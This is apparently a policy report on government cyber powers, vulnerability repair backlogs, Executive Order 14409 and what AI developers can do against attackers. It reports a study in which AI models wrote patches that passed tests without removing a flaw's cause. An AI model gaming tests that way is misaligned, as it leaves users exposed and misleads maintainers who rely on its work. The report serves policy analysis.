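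Once the rule applies, a company will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can ask for information and then issue a subpoena. Regulators cannot punish a company based on what its report contains, and the public cannot obtain the report under freedom of information law.

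CISA's 2024 draft would cover every organisation in the 16 critical infrastructure sectors that is too large to count as a small business, plus smaller ones that meet criteria for their sector. An incident would count if it caused a substantial loss of data or of access to systems, seriously affected safety, significantly disrupted operations, or came through a significant breach at a supplier. At public meetings in June, companies told CISA that this would overwhelm it with reports of minor incidents. Fein and colleagues note that the act excuses a company from reporting if it has already sent a similar report to another federal agency, but CISA's draft named no existing report that would qualify. A hospital might therefore have to write two reports while its staff were trying to restore patient records.

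The companies have a point about volume, but CISA could also hear about too few AI-enabled attacks, because many of the victims would be small firms that the rule doesn't require to report. A report filed within 72 hours may come too late to stop an intrusion that takes three hours, but it is soon enough to help reveal that 50 companies have the same problem. In November CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form to help it spot such links.

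The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but doesn't require anyone to share it. A bank that finds an attacker's internet address can pass it to the government or a rival bank without fear of a lawsuit, including one under competition law. According to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, the act also authorises companies to monitor for threats and run defensive measures.

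These protections are in force only until 11 December 2026. They first expired on 30 September 2025. Congress revived them that November and renewed them again in February 2026, retroactive to the original expiry date, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Congress passed the latest stopgap in September. Banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

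The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee in charge of the law. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Paul demands an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. The 2015 act doesn't deal with such posts, and Paul's Democratic counterpart, Gary Peters, accuses him of confusing the act with the agency CISA, which has the same initials. Before the November elections, Roll Call suggested that the decision might fall to the next Congress, and that a Democratic Senate majority could negotiate a version of the law updated for AI. The protections will lapse before the next Congress begins unless the current one extends them again.

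It is unclear how much a lapse would matter. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that the uncertainty had caused little change among companies already sharing but might be discouraging others from starting. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026), Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs said some organisations stopped sharing altogether during the 2025 lapse. Both could be right, since Daniel's members are unusually committed to sharing. A company with cautious lawyers may stop, and in an emergency even a day's delay for legal advice would leave other targets without a warning.

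### One flaw in four places

Suppose attackers find a flaw in software that many manufacturers use in their network equipment. The same week, they use it to break into a federal agency, a power company, a private hospital and thousands of home routers. A patch exists, and CISA wants it on every machine within a day.

| System | What the government can order | What gap remains |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | CISA can order it to patch or disconnect | The agency may be late or may not know where the equipment is |
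| Power company | The Energy Secretary can order emergency measures if the president identifies a grid emergency | No order is available if the attack threatens only office systems or local lines |
| Private hospital | Nobody can order an emergency patch; a court can let the FBI remove malicious code | The hospital stays vulnerable until it patches |
| Home routers | Nobody can order the owners to patch; a court can let the FBI remove malicious code | The flaw remains, and most owners don't know about it |

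CISA could send its directive to the agency the same day. Before the government could order the power company to act, officials would have to persuade the president that the flaw endangered the grid, probably before they knew how far the intruders had got. If the attackers were only reading office email, the president might refuse, even though such access is often the first step towards the control room.

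The government would phone the hospital. The Department of Health and Human Services could later fine it for failing to protect patient data, but that wouldn't get the patch installed tonight. If CISA could see the vulnerable equipment but not tell whose it was, it could try to find out with a subpoena. The FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to delete the attackers' code, but it would first have to find the code, write a safe command to remove it and prepare the application. In the Exchange case, the warrant came more than five weeks after the patch.

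The routers' maker can do more to fix them than the government can. If the routers update automatically, the maker can fix most of them overnight. If they don't, the government can publish advice and ask internet providers to contact their customers. Some providers could also block the attackers' traffic. None of that fixes a router whose maker no longer issues patches, so its owner may have to replace it.

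### How Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom do it

Australia could give the hospital an order if it had an intensive care unit, because the country's critical infrastructure law covers such hospitals. In a serious cyber incident, a minister can authorise officials to demand information from an operator or direct it to take specific action. As a last resort, the minister can have the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, change or disconnect the operator's computers itself.

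The Australian government can order action or intervene directly only if an incident threatens the country's stability, defence or national security and no other law offers a practical solution. The minister must first find that the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, and that the measure is proportionate and technically feasible. The prime minister and defence minister must both agree to any direct intervention. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, and the law protects operators who comply in good faith. Court review is weaker than usual because operators can't challenge these decisions through the standard statutory route.

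Japan passed its active cyber defence laws in May 2025 and is phasing them in until 2027. The police, and in the most serious cases the armed forces, will be able to enter and disable servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad. The government may also collect technical data about internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders, such as addresses and times, but not the content of messages. An independent commission must normally approve these measures in advance, though officials can disable a server first and report it afterwards if there's no time. In the example, Japan could disable the server that controlled the hijacked routers, which would help all the victims at once, but the hospital would still need its patch.

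Britain has one very broad power and some narrower ones. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make temporary regulations in an emergency that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including taking over private property. It must show that the need is urgent and that existing laws aren't enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. A court can also strike down the regulations.

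Under the UK's Communications Act 2003, ministers can order the telecoms regulator to restrict or suspend a provider's service for reasons of national security or public safety. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, proposed a power to direct an individual company that runs an essential service. This power would be much better suited to dealing with one unpatched power company, which hardly justifies emergency regulations for the whole country.

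### Should the US government have more power?

In 2010, a US Senate bill would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and impose temporary measures on the most important private networks. Critics called it an "internet kill switch", and it never became law. Its sponsors replied that section 706 of the Communications Act already gave the president a cruder power with fewer limits. That was a good argument, because a president with only crude powers may use them when a more precise order would be enough.

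The United States already has a narrower model for pipelines. After a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued emergency security directives to pipeline companies. TSA can issue these directives without the usual public consultation, but they lapse after 90 days unless a government review board approves them. The companies complained that the detailed technical rules didn't suit their equipment and could disrupt operations. In 2022 TSA rewrote the rules to set goals and let each company choose how to meet them. The complaint was justified, but the emergency power let TSA act within weeks and correct its mistakes later.

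A regulator that acts without clear legal authority can end up in court. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems by reinterpreting an existing inspection rule. Three states sued, water industry groups joined them, and an appeals court put the requirement on hold. The agency withdrew it that October. The case is a fair argument for granting clear powers in advance, because the dispute took months and an emergency would be over in days.

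Opponents' most practical objection is that a government order, such as a compulsory patch, could break the systems it was meant to protect. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals.

Suppose there are 5,000 hospitals, and half would install a patch within a day without being told. If attackers would break into 4% of the other 2,500, an order that made those hospitals patch in time would prevent 100 break-ins. If the patch crashed systems at 1% of them, it would also cause 25 outages. Assuming an outage is as bad as a break-in, the order would be worthwhile at that rate, but would do more harm than good if the patch failed at more than 4% of those 2,500 hospitals. Officials should therefore test a patch on medical equipment before they order hospitals to install it, and let a hospital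 refuse if it can show that installing it would endanger patients. An order to disconnect needs stronger justification because it interrupts service at every hospital that obeys.

Liability is easier to fix. If a hospital obeys an order and a patient is harmed as a result, the hospital will want to know who pays. Congress could protect organisations that follow an order carefully, much as Australia does, and compensate anyone harmed. Without that protection, a hospital's lawyers might advise it to resist the order.

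The surveillance objection depends on what the power allows. Officials learn almost nothing about anyone by ordering a patch to be installed, but they can learn a great deal by entering a private network or collecting traffic data, and they may later want to use that information for something else. Paul's complaint about pressure on social media companies concerns a different activity but reflects a similar distrust. A law could reduce the surveillance risk by allowing orders to patch or disconnect specific equipment while requiring a judge's approval before officials enter a private system.

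The case for a limited power of this kind over essential services is stronger than the case against, provided each order expires within days and an independent body reviews it. But federal agencies already have to obey CISA, and most still missed its cloud security deadline. A small hospital with one technician can't patch 300 machines overnight even if the law requires it, so the government would also have to send people to help.

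## How can dangerous flaws be fixed before they are exploited?

An order to install a patch has no effect until someone has written it. AI models now find vulnerabilities faster than people can check and repair them, so most of the delay comes after discovery.

### From a finding to an installed patch

An AI model's finding has to go through six steps before it makes anyone safer:

1. Validation: somebody reproduces the problem and confirms that an attacker could use it.
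2. Removal of duplicates: somebody checks whether others have already found the same flaw.
3. Private report: the finder tells the maintainers, the people who look after the code.
4. Repair: a maintainer writes and tests a fix.
5. Release: the maintainers publish the patch, and distributors package it for their users.
6. Installation: everyone who runs the software installs it.

The best public figures on the first four steps come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. It let organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview, about 50 according to The Next Web, find flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without publishing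 what they found. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with another programme into three levels of access, according to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source work. On 2 November they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
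| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, of which 3,225 had no outside check |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Validation is the first step to become a bottleneck. The outside firms had checked only 17% of the candidate bugs, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". Anthropic has confirmed some bugs that it has not yet had the capacity to report. The firms judged 94.2% of the candidates they checked to be real, but that includes bugs someone had already reported and bugs the maintainers do not intend to fix.

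Projects can now ask for unchecked findings, which leaves their maintainers to validate them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes the results at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of 34 published reports, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it was receiving so many. A serious flaw mistakenly rated low or medium would therefore be visible to attackers as soon as it was reported.

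Severity labels from an AI model don't save maintainers much reading. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

Duplicate findings also take up time, and slow reporting gives other researchers time to find the same flaw. Garrity's September review found that maintainers had already patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck blamed slow reporting for the rise in duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, from two in September to over 1,600 in November. That rise is poor evidence of delay, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a second record of one of Anthropic's own findings.

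Repair is the slowest of the measured steps. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's review of the ledger found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%. Anthropic's total of 629 fixes gives a rate of about 12%. KIberblick explains that the lower figure counts only entries marked "fixed", while the higher one includes every fix that maintainers have released. The higher figure is the better measure of repairs, and VulnCheck has a reason to prefer the lower, more dramatic one because it sells vulnerability data.

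Anthropic has been reporting flaws much faster than maintainers can patch them. A May message on Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, quotes Anthropic's totals at the time as 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Over the next five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, the 4,458 reported but unpatched flaws would take almost four years to clear, even if Anthropic reported no more. Some of those reports are wrong or too trivial to need a fix, so the actual backlog is smaller.

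Better checking of reported flaws may help get them fixed. KIberblick double-checks every finding from its own AI-assisted search and sends maintainers a reproducible proof. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. The sample is small and the figure is self-reported, but it suggests that maintainers respond well to reports they can trust.

AI could also write the fixes. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two models from mid-2026 to patch six serious and complicated flaws. Few of the patches blocked every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and most flaws are easier to fix than these six. For now, an experienced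 engineer has to review each patch, so the shortage of maintainers remains.

Nobody has comparable figures for the installation of fixes. One of the most serious flaws Glasswing found could let an attacker impersonate a legitimate service. It was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in cars and industrial equipment. wolfSSL's maintainers could fix the library once, but every device maker then has to build the new version into its products, and every owner has to install it.

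### Choosing 1,400 flaws out of 100,000

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* notes that some of the increase comes from record-keepers adding old flaws to the catalogues.

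Attackers exploit about 1.4% of published flaws, or roughly 1,400 out of 100,000. Suppose a national team can study 10,000 flaws a year and make sure that essential services fix them. If it picks them at random, it will cover about 140 of the 1,400. If it ranks them well enough to catch 80% of the 1,400, it will cover 1,120. Ranking therefore lets the same staff cover eight times as many exploited flaws, while doubling the staff without ranking would only double the number.

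A single hospital faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If its products account for 2% of all published flaws, it has 2,000 to deal with. Attackers will exploit about 28 of them, but the hospital doesn't know in advance which ones. Ranking matters most for equipment that staff must test and update by hand. Microsoft's monthly update, by contrast, delivers hundreds of fixes at once, so a hospital that installs it doesn't have to rank them. This helps when there are many flaws to fix. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Microsoft issued 1,415 advisories in October, including one for a flaw attackers were already exploiting, compared with about 100 a month before June.

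The figure of 1.4% is only a rough guide, because more organisations can now assign catalogue numbers, which raises the count of published flaws without making anyone less safe. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide exploited flaws by published ones. The number of exploited flaws is a better measure of danger, and it is rising. Google's researchers counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Cisco Talos found a smaller rise of 37% in CISA's list of exploited flaws, while published flaws rose by 105%.

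The share of flaws that attackers exploit could also jump, because it was measured when most exploits took skilled people days or weeks to write. An attacker with $100,000 can buy five exploits at $20,000 each, and will choose flaws in very common software. If AI cuts the price to $200, the same money buys 500, and a flaw in a program that only 300 dental practices use becomes worth exploiting. If the share rose to 5%, attackers would exploit 5,000 flaws out of 100,000. A ranking based on past attacks would probably miss many of the additional 3,600, because attackers used to ignore flaws of that kind.

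Patches can also help attackers. Google's researchers think hackers may find it easier to have AI compare a program before and after a patch than to look for unknown flaws. Every patch that Glasswing produces can therefore increase the risk to users who delay installing it.

There is little sign of such a jump so far. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported in July that attackers had used about 1% of the flaws AI had found. By November, they had used two of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. Attackers may not need many flaws, since one good way into a common product gives them more victims than they can handle. Governments should rank flaws by current evidence, but check at least monthly whether attackers have started using low-ranked ones.

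### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Its second section deals with defending computer systems. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives for civilian agencies and expand programmes that offer AI-enabled defensive tools. The military and the operators of national security systems had the same 30 days to prioritise their own defences. That month, CISA issued its directive with three-day patching deadlines.

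CISA also had to help small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools and services, including in some cases the most capable AI models. A model would be useful to a utility that can act on the flaws the model finds. A rural hospital with one technician might only get a long list of flaws that its equipment makers have to fix, so it would gain more from a service that installs patches and monitors the network.

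The order provided no new money. It told the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to applicants developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities. Glasswing's figures suggest this is the wrong priority, because detection is already far ahead of repair. Paying maintainers to check reports and write fixes would probably prevent more attacks.

The most ambitious part of section 2 is the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which the Treasury had to form in consultation with CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director. It is supposed to stop different teams from scanning the same software, confirm which flaws are real, decide which ones need fixing first and help distribute patches. Participation is voluntary for companies.

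The clearinghouse launched on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) said it had already begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. The clearinghouse can't order a company to fix anything, and at launch the administration had not named the agency that would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Two weeks later, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), there was still no guidance on how companies could take part, how their information would be protected or how flaws would be ranked.

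Some details followed in August, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Reports would arrive through VINCE, an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center has handled vulnerability reports for decades. CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. But six months after the order, the government does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many flaws it has confirmed or whether any patch came out sooner because of it, so outsiders cannot establish whether the clearinghouse has made anyone safer.

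Experts disagree about whether the clearinghouse should exist. Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were coordinating well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it confirmed findings, removed duplicates and passed fixes to everyone affected. But she warned that the Carnegie Mellon centre had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard said that telling people about a flaw and what to do about it was an important role for the government. Lorenc has an interest in the question because Chainguard has started its own coordination scheme, as have IBM with Red Hat, and the Linux Foundation.

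The government is best suited to warning operators, because officials know which products hospitals and utilities depend on and which ones foreign hackers are targeting. The maintainers of a small open-source project know neither. The case for having the government confirm findings is weaker, since Anthropic already pays six firms to do it and still can't keep up.

Companies also have a legal reason not to share their vulnerabilities. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warns that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by doing so. The protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 cover information about vulnerabilities, so banks will have even more reason to hesitate if those protections lapse on 11 December.

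### The PHP emergency and Log4Shell

The PHP flaws of October 2026 went through all six steps in public. The maintainers had planned to release the patch on Thursday 22 October at 11 a.m. US Eastern time.

News of the flaws leaked in several places on 20 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous post on the forum Hacker News that soon disappeared, though screenshots of it had already spread. A screenshot of the attack tool leaked too. The security company watchTowr then confirmed that the flaws were real, and the maintainers brought the release forward by a day.

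For most of a day, administrators knew that a serious threat was coming but not what to do about it. The rumours were right about the severity, since an attacker could take over a common type of server before the website's own code had even started. But Daubois says they got most of the practical details wrong. One rumoured fix was to change a single PHP setting. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a PHP developer who replied that the only protection was to upgrade, which nobody could do yet. Some operators cut off access, the one measure sure to work. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to their sites, as Irei recounts, and governments took some of theirs offline.

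CISA issued its patching order to civilian agencies five days after the release and four days after Amazon published evidence of an attack. CISA could have written most of that order in advance, leaving only the version numbers and a deadline to fill in. A national cyber agency could also prepare a short public notice for leaks like this one, telling operators whether to take a system offline and when to expect the patch.

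Two more flaws came to light after the patch. On 23 October, PHP's maintainers warned of another way to run code on a server, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026). Because the flaw affected only unusual configurations, they recommended turning off a feature and left the repair for the next routine release. A month later, researchers reported the second, phpAfterShell. If something interrupted PHP while it was overwriting a visitor's stored session, an attacker could again run code, according to Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026).

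The closest precedent is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record events. An attacker could type a special line of text into a login page or chat box. When the program recorded the text, Log4j treated it as an instruction to fetch code from the attacker's server and run it.

| | Log4Shell (2021) | PHP2Shell (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Time from private report to patch | About two weeks | 71 days from the first working attack |
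| How the secret got out | Exploit code appeared online | Posts, screenshots and a video |
| Earliest known attack | About nine days before wide publicity | Four days before the patch |
| Where the flaw was | Hidden inside thousands of products | Mostly on web servers |
| Follow-up | Three more releases that month | Two more flaws within five weeks |

Log4Shell was harder to fix because many organisations didn't know they had Log4j. It could be inside a component of another product, where only that product's maker could replace it. One US cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours on its response. In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts, expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. PHP is easier to find, and its users can often update it without waiting for another supplier.

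In both cases people expected a catastrophe that did not come. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4Shell, and found that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted. The rush to patch may still have been worthwhile, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. A government can't predict the outcome of the next case from these two, especially if attackers can use AI to adapt an exploit to each kind of server. Both cases also needed more than one patch, so a response plan should keep staff available for a second round and allow for operators being tired by then.

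### When the update causes the emergency

Patching faster has its own risks. On 19 July 2024, a small but faulty update to CrowdStrike's protection software supplied 21 inputs to a program built to take 20. The mismatch made the program read memory it shouldn't have, and because it ran in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many would not restart normally, so staff had to go to each machine and delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment, which is the kind of disruption an attacker would want to cause.

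CrowdStrike's update was routine, but the company handled it as though speed mattered more than testing. It released new versions of its software in stages but sent updates to its attack-detection rules to every customer at once. An automatic check should have caught the mistake in the update, but the check also had a bug. CrowdStrike later began releasing rule updates in stages and gave customers more control over when they received them.

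If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty July 2024 update to 1% of its customers' computers and waited two hours, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In an ordinary week, a two-hour delay does almost no harm. But attackers began exploiting the WordPress flaw of July 2026 after 90 minutes, so the same delay could do serious harm to a website under attack.

The delay before installing a patch should depend on how exposed the machine is. A public web server can get an emergency patch almost immediately, because it is in the most danger and its owner can usually restore an earlier version. A computer that controls a ventilator or a pump should wait for tests on identical equipment, and its operator can disconnect it from the internet in the meantime. A government that shortens patching deadlines should pay for those tests, since AI-written patches and larger monthly releases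 make a repeat of the July 2024 CrowdStrike outage more likely.

### Europe's duty to report exploited flaws

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. A company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go through one platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team normally passes them to other countries where the product is used.

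A duty on software makers to report exploited flaws gives governments information that victims can't supply. A clinic may know only that its files are locked, while the maker of its software may know that the same flaw let attackers into 40 other clinics. The maker's report could reach national teams while most customers still have time to disconnect.

The duty to report begins only when the maker knows that an attacker has used the flaw, so it would not have required anyone to report the PHP flaws in August, when only researchers had a working attack. Nonprofits that support open-source software also have lighter duties and face no fines. That is reasonable for a small group of maintainers, but it will mean fewer reports about some of the most widely used code.

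Limiting reports to exploited flaws also reduces the harm from a leak. Telling a few dozen officials about a flaw that attackers already have adds less danger than telling them about a secret one. In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security experts warned that under the European Commission's original proposal, government agencies would build up a database of unpatched flaws and might use it for spying. Under the final law, a national team can delay sharing a report when there are good security reasons.

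### Who should hold the unfixed flaws?

Gold Eagle may collect flaws that attackers don't yet know about, so losing its store would be much more dangerous. Moussouris described it as a single place to "hit the bug jackpot". On a smaller scale, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, discovered in 2015 that an intruder had been reading its private list of bugs. The intruder had seen 53 severe flaws, ten of them unfixed at the time, and used at least one to attack Firefox users. A national store could contain thousands of flaws in the software that banks and hospitals run. A theft would be worse when exploits are easy to write, because a thief with a capable model could try every entry instead of choosing a few.

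Intelligence agencies pose a different risk because they may not report a flaw that they can use to spy on foreign governments. The NSA knew of a flaw in Windows for years and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. The agency told Microsoft only after losing control of the exploit, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to over 200,000 computers, disrupting British hospitals.

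China requires software makers to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours. In 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after one of the company's engineers found the Log4Shell flaw and told the software's maintainers before telling the ministry. Companies have a good reason to report late or vaguely if they expect the government to use their reports for spying.

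The US executive order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA, among other agencies, about the clearinghouse. The NSA has useful expertise, but it also runs spying operations that depend on unfixed flaws. No public rule bars it from keeping a reported flaw open, so researchers have no assurance that it won't. The government already has a process for deciding whether to disclose flaws its own agencies find. Flaws reported for repair should be exempt from that process and go straight to the maintainer.

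Keeping flaws out of government hands doesn't remove the risk, because Anthropic already holds thousands of unfixed ones. Its public ledger shows one way to reduce the danger. Until Anthropic has notified the maintainer, the ledger shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. It then adds the report's status and severity ratings, but doesn't name the software or the type of flaw until the disclosure deadline has passed. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but Anthropic can later use it to prove what it knew and when. Somebody still has to compare descriptions to find duplicates, because two researchers who describe the same flaw in different words will produce different hashes.

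A civilian body with long experience of handling reports, such as CISA or the Carnegie Mellon centre, is the best choice to run a central store. The store should hold as little as possible, which for most flaws means only the affected product, the person to contact and the deadline. The finder and the maintainer would keep the technical details. Full details would enter the store only when a flaw affected many suppliers who had to release fixes together, and staff would delete them once the fixes were out. A thief could still learn which products had serious unfixed flaws, but would have to find most of the flaws again.

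## What can governments ask or require of AI developers?

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can see what attackers ask the model to do and can block their access without touching a victim's computers. No government agency can do either directly. US officials can ask a developer for almost any kind of help but can compel very little of it.

### Seven things a developer can do

A developer can take the first two measures in this table before an attack and the other five during one. The times are rough estimates for a company that has prepared.

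| Measure | How fast it works | Whom it can harm | Can the US government compel it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn officials of a new capability | Weeks before release | Almost nobody, unless the warning leaks | No |
| Give defenders early access | Weeks or months before release | Organisations left off the list | No |
| Report misuse | Hours to days after discovery | Customers whose data goes to officials | State laws cover serious incidents; a court can order records about a suspect |
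| Block accounts | Minutes, once the company knows which ones | Customers it blocks by mistake | Not generally, though sanctions can forbid serving a named foreign group |
| Tighten filters | Hours to days | Security staff doing similar work | No |
| Limit a feature | Hours to days | Businesses that rely on it | No |
| Withdraw a model | Hours | Every user, including defenders | Partly; officials used export controls to force a withdrawal in June 2026 |

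Early access has the best evidence. *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready* (Bailey, 2026) reports that Mozilla's Firefox team used Claude Mythos Preview to fix more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined. Most organisations would gain less than Mozilla, which writes its own browser and can fix it without waiting for a supplier.

Warnings depend more on trust. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Bailey argues that this made it harder for Anthropic to warn the government about what was coming. That is plausible, but Bailey gives no example of a warning the government didn't receive, and the US government was among the first to get Mythos Preview. The loss of trust is more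 likely to affect warnings in an emergency, when a company must decide quickly whether to volunteer bad news.

A developer can block an account quickly, but finding all of an attacker's accounts takes longer. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign it detected in 2025 and banned accounts as it identified them. Attackers can also return under other names. In November 2026, CyberScoop reported that, according to the NCSC, some attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models.

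Filters catch attackers whom the developer hasn't identified. A filter, or classifier, is usually a separate program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The main drawback is that filters also block defenders, because testing a network looks much like attacking it. Suppose a model receives a million security-related requests a day, of which 1,000 come from attackers. A stricter filter that stops 90% of the attackers' requests and wrongly stops 2% of the others would block 900 dangerous requests and nearly 20,000 legitimate ones. A developer can reduce that harm by exempting defenders it has already verified, but it can't verify thousands of hospitals and security firms in the middle of an attack.

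Limiting a feature can be more precise than withdrawing the whole model. For example, a developer might stop new customers from letting the model run commands on a network unattended, while existing customers keep their access. Withdrawing the model should be the last resort, because defenders would lose it during an incident, when they need it most, and attackers may have another model.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

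The Trump administration considered a much stronger system before it issued the order. In early May, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said officials were studying a process that would release models only after they had been proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Bailey recounts that chief of staff Susie Wiles had backed away from the idea by that evening.

The order that President Trump signed on 2 June relies on cooperation. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up two things, one of which is a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The results help the NSA director decide whether to designate a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the CISA director.

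The second is a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. And it can work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Because the partners get access only after the government's period ends, the public may wait considerably longer than a month for the model.

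A clause in section 3 also bars using the section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only section 3, so the government can still use its powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. The clause also doesn't bind a future president. The law firm DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026) notes that executive orders are not permanent and that some people want Congress to write the standards into law.

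### How officials carried it out

The administration finished the framework at the start of August and went through it with leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the text. The order classifies the test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. On 3 August, an official said that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" the details to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

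Most of what outsiders know therefore comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit a nearly final model for review by officials from several agencies. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and even the developer's staff have limited use of the model.

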